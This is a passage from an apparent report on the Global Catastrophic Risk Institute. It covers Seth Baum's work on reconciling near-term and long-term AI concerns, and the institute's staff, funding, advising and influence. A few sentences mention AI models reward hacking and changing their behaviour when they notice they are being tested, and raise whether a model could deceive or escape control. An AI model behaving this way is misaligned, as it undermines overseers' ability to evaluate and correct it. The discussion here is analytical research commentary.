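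Baum's later work shows how the label "politicized skepticism" could be misapplied. He doubts that large language models are close to taking over the world, and an industry group could quote him to argue against regulation. The group would be engaging in politicized skepticism, but that would have no bearing on whether Baum was right. To show that a skeptic's own purpose is political, a critic needs evidence like ExxonMobil's internal documents, in which researchers found that the company's private statements differed from its public ones. A mistake or a payment from industry is a good reason to check someone's argument carefully, but neither is enough to show why the person made it.

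## Medium-term AI and the split between near-term and long-term concerns

O'Sullivan's complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms is older than the companies' warnings. In 2016, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, called worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". One of her examples was racially biased software for evaluating criminals, which led to harsher sentences for African Americans.

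In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) calls people with Crawford's priorities presentists and the people she was criticizing futurists. Presentists want attention to go to AI that exists or soon will, while futurists want it to go to radically transformative AI that may come later. Baum took neither side, and had already argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Baum, 2016) that nobody had to choose between the two kinds of danger because some measures would reduce both.

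### The case for each side

Some early AI researchers were futurists. In 1965, I. J. Good predicted that a machine more intelligent than people would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it told them how to control it. When such predictions failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems, and many came to think that talk of human-level AI hurt the field's reputation. The dispute over human-level AI revived in the 2010s, when deep learning began to work well and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of such AI to a wide audience.

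The futurists' best argument is ethical. If all lives count equally, no matter when people live, then most of the people who matter may not have been born yet. Even a small chance that AI could end civilization would then outweigh nearly anything AI does this year. Baum notes the irony that some futurists appeal to equality when they treat biased software as a minor issue, because it may have little effect on the distant future, even though equality is also the reason racial bias is wrong.

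Presentists can reply that today's harms have identifiable victims, and that researchers can check whether a remedy works. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Baum traces futurism largely to moral philosophy but presentism mostly to professional habits, such as a dislike of speculation and a fear of losing respectability. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, give better reasons for presentism. Someone might think we owe more to people alive today or to the worst off, or doubt that anyone can usefully prepare for technology that does not exist yet.

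That last doubt is serious. Suppose $10 million of safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. If it lowers the chance by one in a million, it saves an expected 8,000 lives, even without counting future generations. If it lowers the chance by only one in a billion, it saves an expected eight. Nobody can tell beforehand which figure is closer to the truth. A futurist can restore the advantage by adding trillions of future lives to the calculation, but not if the research has no effect or makes things worse.

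The two sides have also talked past each other. Oren Etzioni cited a survey of experts to show that superintelligence was not coming soon, and suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention. But as Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied, Bostrom's argument never depended on superintelligence being close.

### Work that serves both sides

Baum thought the split between presentists and futurists mattered less than the one between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who develop it for its effects on society. Presentists and futurists who cared about those effects could then stop fighting each other and try to win over everyone else. He named three kinds of work they could share.

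Baum's first aim was to make concern for society normal among AI researchers. He would usually start with issues such as bias or the safety of self-driving cars, because researchers find them easier to take seriously. He expected this concern to last until the AI then considered long-term arrived. He also thought some researchers who began to think about ethics would come to care about future generations, as many futurists had.

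The second was technical research that applies to any AI. Baum's example was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper led by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. It described its problems in terms of near-term systems, but Amodei considered them just as relevant to advanced AI. People in both factions praised the paper.

The third was policy. Governments that dealt with near-term AI would hire people who understood the technology and set up institutions that could handle later versions of it. Baum also suggested wording rules broadly enough that they would still apply as the technology changed, for example by telling developers to choose whichever design is more beneficial to society. Such a rule would be very hard to enforce, since it doesn't specify who decides what is beneficial.

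The technical part of the proposal has held up best. One of the five problems in Amodei's paper was reward hacking, which developers now struggle with in commercial models. The new division into intellectualists and societalists has been less useful. Many companies in GCRI's 2020 survey said they wanted to benefit humanity, so a developer can easily claim to be a societalist. Companies that build AI for profit fit neither description. Shared work also covers only part of what each side wants. After funding all of it, a funder still has to divide the remaining money between work on biased software and work on superintelligence.

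### Defining the medium term

Two years later, Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, looked for common ground in the period between the near and long term. Parson, Re and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, had pointed out that this period received much less attention, even though AI might transform society during it while still mostly under human control.

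"Near-term" and "long-term" AI can refer to the date, or to how feasible, certain, capable, consequential or urgent the technology is. Baum used a different measure for each term, defining near-term AI as AI that already exists or that developers have a clear path to building without a major breakthrough, and long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI is everything in between.

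These definitions don't always match when the AI is built or used. The US Air Force plans to fly the B-52H bomber, built in the 1960s, through the 2050s. If it installed 2020 algorithms in the bomber and never replaced them, the bomber would still be using near-term AI 30 years later. AGI would count as long-term AI even if someone built it next year.

Baum's medium-term AI hypothesis is that there is some intermediate period in which AI matters by the standards of both presentists and futurists. Autonomous weapons are a possible example. Medium-term AI might reliably tell soldiers from civilians, which the AI of 2020 could not do, and this matters to presentists who work on armed conflict. Futurists have reason to care about the same weapons because they could contribute to an arms race over AGI.

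The alternative is what Baum calls a "dead zone", a period too uncertain to interest presentists and too unimportant to interest futurists. This becomes more likely the longer the medium term lasts. As an invented example, presentists' interest might halve with every ten years into the future, and futurists' interest with every ten years before AGI. Both groups would then have half their full interest in the midpoint if AGI is 20 years away, but only about 3% if it is 100 years away. Baum's own sketch of such curves was also only an illustration, but the example shows how much the hypothesis depends on when AGI arrives, which nobody knows.

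Baum tested the hypothesis by working out what each side ought to care about, given its values. He didn't ask any presentists or futurists, though he acknowledged that their actual opinions would matter more for ending the dispute.

### Institutions, cooperation and the military

Baum examined four areas and found mixed support. The clearest support came from governance institutions, because they can last a long time. The five permanent seats on the UN Security Council date from the end of the Second World War, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has been active since 1988. Canada and France had recently proposed a similar body for AI, the Global Partnership on AI. Its early documents covered privacy, jobs and human rights but not AGI. Baum thought people who cared about AGI could bring it up once the body was running.

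He called this support strong, but it relies mostly on comparisons with other institutions. Durability can also be a problem. The Security Council has kept its permanent members partly because countries cannot agree on new ones, and an AI institution could become just as hard to change. Both sides would then have a reason to care about it, mainly because it would be in their way.

The results were unclear for collective action, such as an agreement among developers not to neglect safety in a race to AGI. Baum considered three standard solutions:

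- Governments can regulate, but he thought a powerful global regulator was very unlikely and even a modest treaty would be difficult.
- Private owners can control access to something everyone needs. The few companies that make advanced chips could in theory demand that AI developers cooperate, but most of the benefit would go to other people, so the chipmakers have little incentive.
- Developers can organize themselves. The Partnership on AI, which promotes ethical principles, had just gained its first Chinese member, Baidu, but such groups were too new to judge.

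Events have since weakened the case for the third solution, because leading companies have retreated from their promises to pause.

Baum found substantial support in the case of the military. Armed forces plan over decades, and a 2017 report for the US Department of Defense had already discussed AGI. The report also raised concerns about whether AI weapons would be reliable and who would be accountable for them, so Baum thought militaries could be a useful voice for safety. Their caution might not last in a war. When asked whether the United States would go on opposing autonomous weapons, Larry Schuette of the Office of Naval Research replied, "Is it December eighth or December sixth?" He was referring to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, after which the United States dropped its opposition to unrestricted submarine warfare.

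Baum was unsure whether militaries would play much of a role in building AGI. So far they have mattered more as customers, which still fits his hypothesis. The reported link between Anthropic and a missile strike in Iran would trouble a presentist because of the victims, while a futurist might worry more that a military was coming to depend on a company that wants to build AGI.

### One company from two points of view

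The remaining area in which Baum tested the hypothesis was corporate development. He asked whether AI might become profitable on the way to AGI, which he had called profit–R&D synergy in the 2017 survey. He left the answer open because it depended on technical questions outside his expertise, but said a close connection between the profitable systems and AGI would strengthen the hypothesis. That connection now exists, so corporate development supports the hypothesis better than it did in 2020.

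Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model to employers, who use it to screen job applicants. The company uses the revenue to train a successor that it hopes will be AGI.

A presentist would start with the applicants, because the model might rank women lower for engineering jobs and the women it rejected might never find out why. The presentist wants outsiders to test the model for bias, employers to tell applicants how they used it, and the company to pay for any harm. A futurist would start with the successor and want outsiders to test whether it deceives people or could escape their control. The futurist also wants someone to have the power to stop the training, even if the company loses money.

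Both would benefit from a law that gave independent auditors access to the company's models and protected employees who reported problems. They would also have reason to object if the company paid for a campaign to cast doubt on the harm.

They would still disagree about what the auditors should focus on. A ban on AI in hiring might satisfy the presentist, but it would hardly delay the successor. The futurist might be satisfied with a pause in training, which would leave the biased model on the market. They might also disagree about whether the company should publish its model for anyone to download. The presentist might like this because outsiders could inspect the model and small firms would depend less on one supplier. The futurist might object because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it.

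Baum's hypothesis holds in this example, since the company matters to both of them. But it implies only a shared interest in the subject, and they still need to negotiate over the rules.

### Other ways to close the gap

Other researchers tried to connect the two sets of issues directly. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that each side has practical reasons to read the other's work. Policies and research directions chosen now could greatly affect advanced AI, so futurists should care about them, and presentists could use the futurists' forecasts and contingency plans. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) went further and argued that existing AI could make other existential risks worse by harming politics and society.

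Prunkl and Whittlestone objected to the two categories themselves, which they thought mixed up four separate questions:

- Capabilities: is the concern about current AI or much more advanced AI?
- Impacts: is it about effects on society now or far in the future?
- Certainty: how well does anyone understand the problem?
- Extremity: how large could the harm be?

Each question has a range of answers, which can combine in ways the usual labels hide. For example, if today's algorithms made inequality permanent, current technology would have a long-term effect. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such cases, and put most of their own work in this area. They recommended that people say exactly what they mean by "near-term" and explain the beliefs behind their priorities.

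This is the better diagnosis, and it also explains why Baum's definitions don't correspond to periods of time, since he measures one end of the scale by feasibility and the other by capability. But clearer terms don't remove the disagreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge that the most extreme problems are often the least certain, and that this tension may be a central cause of the split.

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal idea in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. This is close to Baum's 2018 proposal, and it suits the audit law in the example above. A presentist and a futurist could both vote for the law without settling how much future generations count, so this approach seems more practical than looking for a period that both sides find interesting.

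### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The dispute became more bitter in 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in AI development and industry leaders signed the statement on extinction. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) describes outrage among some AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. An editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay by a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asked in reply why people shouldn't care about both present and future risks.

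Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risk from AI. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

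People who read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less concerned about present harms. Their rating of how much those harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in the second experiment, but did not change significantly in the third, which was larger. All the groups in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause bias, misinformation and job losses than an existential catastrophe.

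This is good evidence that a few alarming articles do not make readers forget about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, went further and concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. The participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, but a foundation with a fixed budget or a legislature with a short session has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding and regulation.

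Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found little support for the argument that discussing existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. Attention to present harms did not fall, and sometimes grew, as talk of existential risk increased. This doesn't rule out distraction, because attention might have grown faster without that talk.

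Discussing present harms may also interest the public more. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote that warnings of extinction had not led to sustained public action. Ten months later, Coxon's resignation drew a great deal of attention to such a warning, though it is too early to know how long that attention will last.

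### What remains of the split

Baum tied his definitions to 2019 and 2020 and expected them to shift. Much of what general-purpose models do today would have counted as medium-term or later under those definitions. Presentists and futurists now often worry about the same products from the same companies, so the difference in timing matters much less than it did.

The ethical argument has changed too. Someone who expects an AI takeover within three years, as Christiano fears, doesn't need to give any weight to people born in the distant future, because most of the victims would be alive today. That person can fully accept the presentists' demand for urgency. The two sides then disagree mainly about the evidence on how likely a catastrophe is and whether anyone can prevent it.

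That disagreement is still strong. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential risk debate "speculative ideology" and contrasts it with job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power. One of its main arguments is that AI has never shown strategic misalignment, meaning the deliberate pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. That claim is harder to defend now that models adjust their behavior when they notice they are being tested, although this behavior is still far from showing that they could take over.

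Researchers in the two camps also rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, studied 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from 12 conferences and found that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. They describe a deep divide, but some of their figures suggest a milder one. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels at random, so most of this reliance on a few people is probably normal for networks of co-authors.

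In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify 3,536 AI ethics and safety papers by how they dealt with the other field. They counted 95.4% as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 mentioned both sets of concerns without really combining them, 59 tried to build connections, and 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack.

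The 95.4% figure overstates disengagement as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it, a deliberate refusal to engage, because their method also counts technical papers whose subjects gave no reason to discuss the other field. The two studies describe the literature up to 2025 and do not show whether the camps have moved closer since Baum wrote. They do suggest that open hostility is much rarer in research papers than one would expect from the public quarrel.

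Public oversight of companies, including independent audits, is also common ground, but few researchers use it. It comes up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count as building connections, and in only one of the 21 such ethics papers. Ethics researchers have long studied how to audit algorithms, so oversight would be a sensible place to try the kind of cooperation Baum proposed in 2018.

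## How the institute is staffed, funded and run

GCRI has done its research with very few paid staff. In 2015, four years after the institute opened, Baum wrote on an online forum that he was still its only full-time employee. A few people were paid to work part-time. Many others were "volunteering", which Baum put in quotation marks because other employers were paying for much of their time. For example, a professor with a related research interest could work on GCRI projects as part of their regular job.

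These people shared no workplace. The profile *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (A Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs Project)* on Idealist, a website for nonprofits, describes them as based across the world and coordinating by phone and internet. Baum wrote in GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* that the institute had adjusted well to the COVID-19 pandemic, partly because its founders had planned for remote work from the start.

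GCRI also relies heavily on outside co-authors. A 2019 paper on the long-term future of civilization had 14 authors and grew out of a workshop Baum led in Gothenburg, Sweden. All nine publications GCRI listed for 2021 had more than one author, and many of the authors worked elsewhere. This gives a small institute expertise it could not afford to hire. But Baum can't tell a colleague at another institution what to work on or when to finish, so joint papers are a poor way to carry out a long research program.

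The same is true of the three senior advisers, Barrett, Gary Ackerman and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Ackerman joined as an affiliate around 2015 and helped with biological threats, which Baum then considered the biggest gap in GCRI's expertise. Baum himself has been a research affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since 2017 and has sat on its advisory board since 2023. He also does a lot of work for academic journals, and his CV lists 22 peer reviews for 2024.

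### From two founders to five people, and then one

The core team grew slowly. Robert de Neufville, a political scientist, got involved in 2013 and became director of communications in 2016. McKenna Fitzgerald joined in 2020 as project manager and research assistant, and led the second survey of AGI projects. Andrea Owe, an ethicist, was an intern in 2018 and a contractor in 2020 before GCRI hired her full-time in 2021. Her hiring brought the core team to five, including Baum and Barrett.

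The five worked together for less than a year, because de Neufville left in December 2021. Barrett also held two outside positions that year, one at a center at the University of California, Berkeley, and one at a nearby nonprofit, so GCRI probably had the equivalent of fewer than five full-time staff even at its peak. Fitzgerald became deputy director. Owe left at the end of 2022, and Fitzgerald followed in January 2023, according to GCRI's *August 2023 Newsletter* (2023).

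The two founders were then on their own again. GCRI's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) describes "a relatively quiet year" of learning and transition. In January 2023, the institute published a statement acknowledging that its team lacked demographic diversity. In late 2024, Barrett became a senior technical adviser at the National Risk Management Center, part of the US government's cybersecurity agency. Baum explained that the new job did not allow Barrett to stay on as director of research. This left Baum as the only member of the core team.

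GCRI's publications did not rise and fall in proportion to its staff. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018 2019 Updates*, Baum reported six research papers in 2018 from about 1.5 full-time workers, on a budget of around $140,000. In 2021, with a team of five and a budget of about $400,000, GCRI listed nine publications, including a blog post and a short comment. That is about $23,000 per paper in 2018 and $44,000 per publication in 2021. The comparison is crude, because the larger team also advised far more people and helped write two sets of guidelines for managing AI. Still, it gives little support to the idea that a GCRI several times larger would have produced several times as much research.

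### Borrowed charitable status

GCRI's fiscal sponsor is Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs (SEE), which has 501(c)(3) federal tax-exempt status. Many foundations look for this status before they give. Donors who give by check make it out to SEE and write the institute's name in the memo line.

GCRI's first sponsor was Blue Marble Space, another young organization led by early-career researchers. It sponsored the institute from November 2011 but then lost its 501(c)(3) status, and GCRI lost its tax-exempt status as a result, which is the main danger of this kind of arrangement. In a notice about the change, GCRI said the loss had left it in a difficult financial position, but that it had no complaints about how Blue Marble Space had treated it. It started looking for other sponsors in April 2013. It also considered becoming a separate charity, but a new sponsor was the fastest way to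 regain tax-exempt status, and the founders did not think they were ready to run a charity.

SEE was better established and already sponsored about 100 projects. Its total revenue was $94.6 million in 2024, according to Impala's *Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs (SEE) Inc*, a profile for fundraisers. GCRI's peak budget would have been less than half a percent of that. SEE was still sponsoring projects in 2026, when the MacArthur Foundation's *Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, Inc* recorded a $50,000 grant to it for a fund in Chicago.

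The service is cheap for an organization of GCRI's size. Grantable's *SEE Fiscal Sponsorship Program*, a directory entry, gives the charge as 6.5%. On a budget of $400,000 this would be $26,000, probably less than a part-time administrator would cost. But a sponsored project doesn't normally file its own tax return, so outsiders can't look up GCRI's income and spending as they can for most American charities. They have to piece the figures together from what the institute and its funders choose to publish.

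### Where the money came from

*Curriculum Vitae* (Baum, 2025) has the fullest list of grants. It covers major items and leaves out some of the money GCRI raised, so the totals here are minimums. The years are those in which Baum records the grants, though some of the money was for work the following year.

| Year | Grants to GCRI | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | Skoll Global Threats Fund, $8,658; Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, $8,400 | $17,058 |
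| 2013 | US Department of Homeland Security | $50,000 |
| 2014 | Homeland Security, $35,000; Global Challenges Foundation, $3,000 | $38,000 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, $100,000; Homeland Security, $100,000; Global Challenges Foundation, $55,000 | $255,000 |
| 2016 | None listed | – |
| 2017 | Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation | $15,000 |
| 2018 | Irlam foundation, $310,000; Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, $25,000 | $335,000 |
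| 2019 | Irlam foundation | $250,000 |
| 2020 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $140,000 |
| 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, $257,000; Irlam foundation, $200,000 | $457,000 |
| 2022 | Irlam foundation | $200,000 |
| 2023 | None listed | – |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $53,000 |

These grants come to about $1.8 million over 14 years, or roughly $130,000 a year. The Irlam foundation gave 54% of the total and the Survival and Flourishing Fund 25%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from wealthy donors, and GCRI's grants came mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The grant most like consulting income came from the Skoll fund, which paid for a survey of research services in the social science of climate change.

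Baum's list seems to omit at least one grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's grants on the list total $397,000 by June 2022, but EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* puts its support at nearly $450,000 by then. If the higher figure is right, the fund had given GCRI about $500,000 by the end of 2024.

The listed grants also help explain which research got done. In 2015, the Global Challenges Foundation paid for a first assessment of the probability and impacts of nuclear war, which became the two models of 2018. The Future of Life Institute, with money from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, funded a study of safe ways to develop superintelligence. Homeland Security paid for work on emerging technologies, including a model of the risk from synthetic biology. But no listed grant was specifically for the integrated assessment, which GCRI had made its flagship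 project. Baum said in 2015 that the institute was patching the assessment together from other projects, and that up to about $1 million a year would suit it well. The grants listed for that year total about a quarter of that amount.

Irlam's support had its largest effect on GCRI's subject matter. Nearly all of it was for work on AI, and every publication that GCRI listed for 2021 was about AI. Baum and Barrett had founded the institute to study all the catastrophic risks together, but for a time it became mostly an AI institute. AI was a reasonable subject to choose, and some of this work was good, but it is hard to argue for working across risks while publishing on only one.

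Baum had tried to raise enough money to escape this. In late 2018 he asked for $1.5 million, which would have paid him, Barrett and de Neufville for three years and left a modest amount for expansion. He already had $250,000 of it. By the end of 2021 the listed grants, including that $250,000, came to about $1.1 million, so the campaign went fairly well. The new money helped GCRI hire Owe. But most of the grants lasted about a year, so GCRI could never be sure of paying five people for long.

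At the end of 2021 the institute had enough reserves to last until the beginning of 2023, and Baum hoped to expand. A year later, according to GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022), the budget was down to about $350,000 a year, the reserves would last until early 2024, and Baum was no longer seeking money to enlarge the team. GCRI still had about a year of reserves when Owe and Fitzgerald left, and Baum wrote only that Owe was going on to "other activities". A shortage of cash doesn't seem to have forced anyone out, though a year of reserves offers little job security.

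The field's finances were also unsettled by the collapse in November 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency company whose philanthropic arm had briefly been a major funder of work on catastrophic risk. FTX is not among the funders on Baum's list, but GCRI responded with a statement that organizations should judge the ethics of prospective funders before accepting their money. This advice is sound but difficult to follow for an institute that gets more than half of its listed income from one foundation.

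### Advising and fellowships

Since 2019, GCRI has invited anyone interested in catastrophic risk to ask for advice. Applicants send a short email about their interests. They can be students or senior professionals, from any country or academic field. Some exchange a few messages with the institute, and others work with it on a project. Baum and his colleagues also introduce people to contacts who might help them.

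The Advising and Collaboration Program peaked in 2021, when GCRI received 96 inquiries from its open call. The fellowship program began the same year. It is more like an award than a job, since it recognizes people who have done good work with GCRI.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People GCRI spoke with | 81 | 54 | 23 |
| Introductions | 44 | 22 | 16 |
| Fellows | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Conversations and introductions both fell as the team shrank, but introductions fell proportionally less. In 2024 there were about seven introductions for every ten people advised, up from between four and five in 2022. The numbers are small, so the increase may mean little, but it suggests that a program run by one or two people can still be useful to those it reaches.

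The program mainly requires time. Irlam's foundation supported it in 2022, but GCRI has not published a separate budget for it. If each conversation took two hours, including the emails before and after, the 81 conversations in 2021 would have taken 162 hours, or about four weeks of one person's work. A team of five could easily spare that time, but it would be a considerable burden for someone working alone.

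In return, GCRI got collaborators. Eight of the 12 fellows in 2021 had come through that year's program and two through earlier ones. Four of that year's participants were due to present research at the annual meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis. The three fellows of 2024 worked on peace in East Asia, on developing the field in Africa, and on links with the insurance industry and undergraduate teaching. The insurance project is a little surprising because Baum said in 2015, after some "funny conversations" with people in the industry, that he was pretty sure insurers could not be persuaded to cover global catastrophes.

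The benefit to the people GCRI advised is harder to judge. Six participants in 2021 provided testimonials, but satisfied participants are the most likely to write them. A better test would be to ask everyone a few years later whether they were working on catastrophic risk and whether the conversation had influenced that. The annual reports for 2021, 2022 and 2024 include counts of conversations and introductions but no follow-up on people's careers. The program still seems a sensible use of a small institute's time, because a single useful introduction could change someone's career and four weeks of work is less than many research papers take.

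### The 2024 annual report

In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum wrote that the institute was ending the year with its smallest team ever, though not because the world lacked risks. He said that even five people was rather small for an organization that had been active for a decade, and added, "I take full responsibility for this."

He partly blamed the field, describing "a siloed environment more interested in targeted work on specific risks". GCRI's grants support this complaint. But he also thought the institute could have done a lot differently, and that much of his recent work to strengthen it was work he "should have done a long time ago". He didn't say what this work was, only that much of it would become visible in 2025.

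One possible explanation is that GCRI's work lacked focus. Asked in 2015 about his biggest mistake, Baum named GCRI's "ad hoc, unfocused mix of projects" and said it would now use the integrated assessment to set its priorities. Nine years later, the five publications in the annual report were about the origin of COVID-19, the status of climate change as a catastrophic risk, AI takeover, the manipulation of values in AI ethics, and whether diversity is good in itself. An institute that works across risks has to cover many subjects, and some of these papers are valuable, such as the COVID-19 report, which surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists on whether the pandemic came from wild animals or from research. But the five publications have no obvious common plan, and a funder might reasonably have been unsure what another grant would support.

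Baum had considered closing GCRI but decided against it because he still saw a need for an independent institute that compares the risks, finds the connections between them and develops solutions. He also argued that specialized work can be counterproductive when it lowers one risk and raises another. GCRI's studies of asteroids and geoengineering support that argument. They show that someone should do such work, but not that it requires an institute. Baum could have written most of the 2024 papers as a professor or an independent scholar. He would have lost the name, the advising program and a legal entity to receive grants, all of which cost little to keep.

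Baum acknowledged that being small "imposes profound limitations" but thought it also made GCRI more agile. The institute had shown this in 2022, when it put part of its effort into public commentary on nuclear risk soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. With only Baum on the core team, however, whatever he takes up next delays everything else, and no other member can take over if he gets sick or tell him that a project is a bad idea. The senior advisers can warn him about a bad project, but only if he asks them.

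### Since 2025

In its 2022 annual report, GCRI proposed a shift toward addressing the public, because very few people in the field were doing so. Baum spent most of 2023 and 2024 working out how to do this. On May 1, 2025, GCRI launched a new website, gcri.org, with four commentary articles by Baum on democracy, AI, world peace and the war in Ukraine. That October he started two YouTube channels, one for the institute and one for his personal views, according to *Updates*, a log on his website.

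Baum has since published frequently. For January to August 2026, he lists nine commentary articles, a paper in *Futures* on what humanity should do with the cosmos, a symposium and a research report. Commentary suits someone working alone because it can appear while the events are still in the news. An article on the Iran war, for example, came out in March. But the commentary articles don't go through the peer review that Baum had long valued.

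The largest group of them is about American democracy. Baum thinks the second Trump administration has made both catastrophe and the loss of democracy more likely, but he traces much of the problem back to around the 1970s, when Americans began to take less part in civic life. He argues that experts, himself included, leave ordinary citizens out when they give technical advice directly to officials, and then have no public support to call on when officials go wrong. He would now rather help citizens to organize, as they did for nuclear arms control in the 1980s. Baum believes that movement helped to end the Cold War, though this is hard to test because nobody knows how the decade would have gone without it. He accepts that citizens can also organize for bad policies, and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example.

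This is a major change for a think tank whose founders wanted to bring risk analysis to decision-makers, and GCRI's legal form limits how far it can go. Baum argues for organizing partly because it helps better politicians win elections. American tax law forbids 501(c)(3) charities such as GCRI from supporting or opposing candidates, though GCRI can study this kind of politics and encourage people to take part in public life. It has also long described itself as nonpartisan, which readers may find harder to accept when its director calls a sitting administration "a major problem".

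The new work still depends on outsiders. In March 2026 GCRI published a symposium on world peace, a collection of articles by invited experts on whether peace is worth pursuing and what practical steps might help. The August report on militaries covers more subjects than one researcher could easily master, and Baum wrote it with four colleagues who have long experience in military affairs and international security.

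Much less is public about how GCRI pays for all this. Baum's list of grants runs to May 2025, and its only entry after 2022 is the $53,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That would have covered less than two months of the institute's spending at its peak.

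## How the work reaches decision-makers and who has used it

Before Baum began writing for citizens, he spent more than a decade trying to reach officials and others with the power to reduce catastrophic risk. He set out his approach in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (2015), a paper on how to motivate people who don't care what happens thousands of years from now.

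### Starting from what people already want

According to the far future argument, people should prevent catastrophes because of their effects on civilization over the next thousands, millions or even billions of years. Baum thinks the argument is sound but doubts that it persuades many people. He cites a study in which people discounted lives saved in 20 years by 25% a year, and lives saved in 100 years by 8% a year. At those rates, saving one person now is worth as much as saving about 87 people in 20 years or 2,200 in a century, and people living thousands of years from now would count for very little.

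Baum offers two other ways to make the case. The first is to point out that most of the catastrophes could happen soon, with exceptions such as the slow warming of the Sun. A measure that cut the chance of a war that would kill 100 million Americans by 1 in 100,000 would save an expected 1,000 lives. US agencies typically value preventing a death at $10 million or more when they assess safety rules, so the measure would be worth at least $10 billion even if future generations counted for nothing.

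The second way is to promote measures that people want for their other benefits, which climate researchers call co-benefits. A mayor who has never thought about the distant future might insulate public buildings to cut the heating bill, improve the buses because people hate their commutes, and put less meat on school menus for the sake of children's health. Buildings, transport and food are three of the sectors that matter most for the environment, so these measures would also slightly reduce the risk from climate change, and later generations would benefit whatever the mayor's reasons.

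Baum also recommends "mainstreaming", in which people add protection against catastrophe to something they are already doing. For example, President Obama's Nuclear Security Summits aimed to keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists, but Baum thinks they also strengthened the general norm against using such weapons.

Some measures require too much sacrifice for either approach to work. A permanent blockade of island nations might protect them from pandemics, but hardly anyone would accept it for the sake of people alive today. Baum still thought people could probably eliminate a large majority of the total risk without mentioning the far future. He gave no numbers and listed the calculation as a task for later research.

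The approach is better for presenting a measure than for choosing one, because someone who always starts with the easiest measures may never reach the important ones. Better buses are easy to promote, for example, but GCRI's nuclear research suggests that giving leaders more time to check a false alarm could matter much more, even though it has few side benefits for voters.

Baum also warned researchers against studying ideal policies that nobody adopts. He noted that economists had spent decades calculating the best carbon tax while most of the world had none. It is also fair to ask whether anyone has acted on GCRI's own research.

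### Being cited and changing a decision

An official may hear about a study, cite it, rely on it and finally do something she would not otherwise have done. Only the last of these reduces any risk, and it is much the hardest to document. The six bodies of GCRI's research have left more evidence of the earlier steps:

| Research | Researchers | Officials | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated assessment | ALLFED and others extended the work on food | NASA's planetary defense office hosted a talk in 2022 | Articles by Baum in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and Scientific American |
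| Nuclear war | Debate over methods in *Futures* | Talks at diplomatic meetings in 2014 and 2015 | Article by Baum for BBC Future, 2022 |
| AI takeover | Talks to AI researchers at Berkeley and in Japan | No clear example | Article by Baum for Project Syndicate, 2018, with 11 reprints |
| AGI surveys | Two citations in a 2018 review of AGI safety | No clear example | No clear example |
| Politicized doubt | Reprints in an essay collection | No clear example | No clear example |
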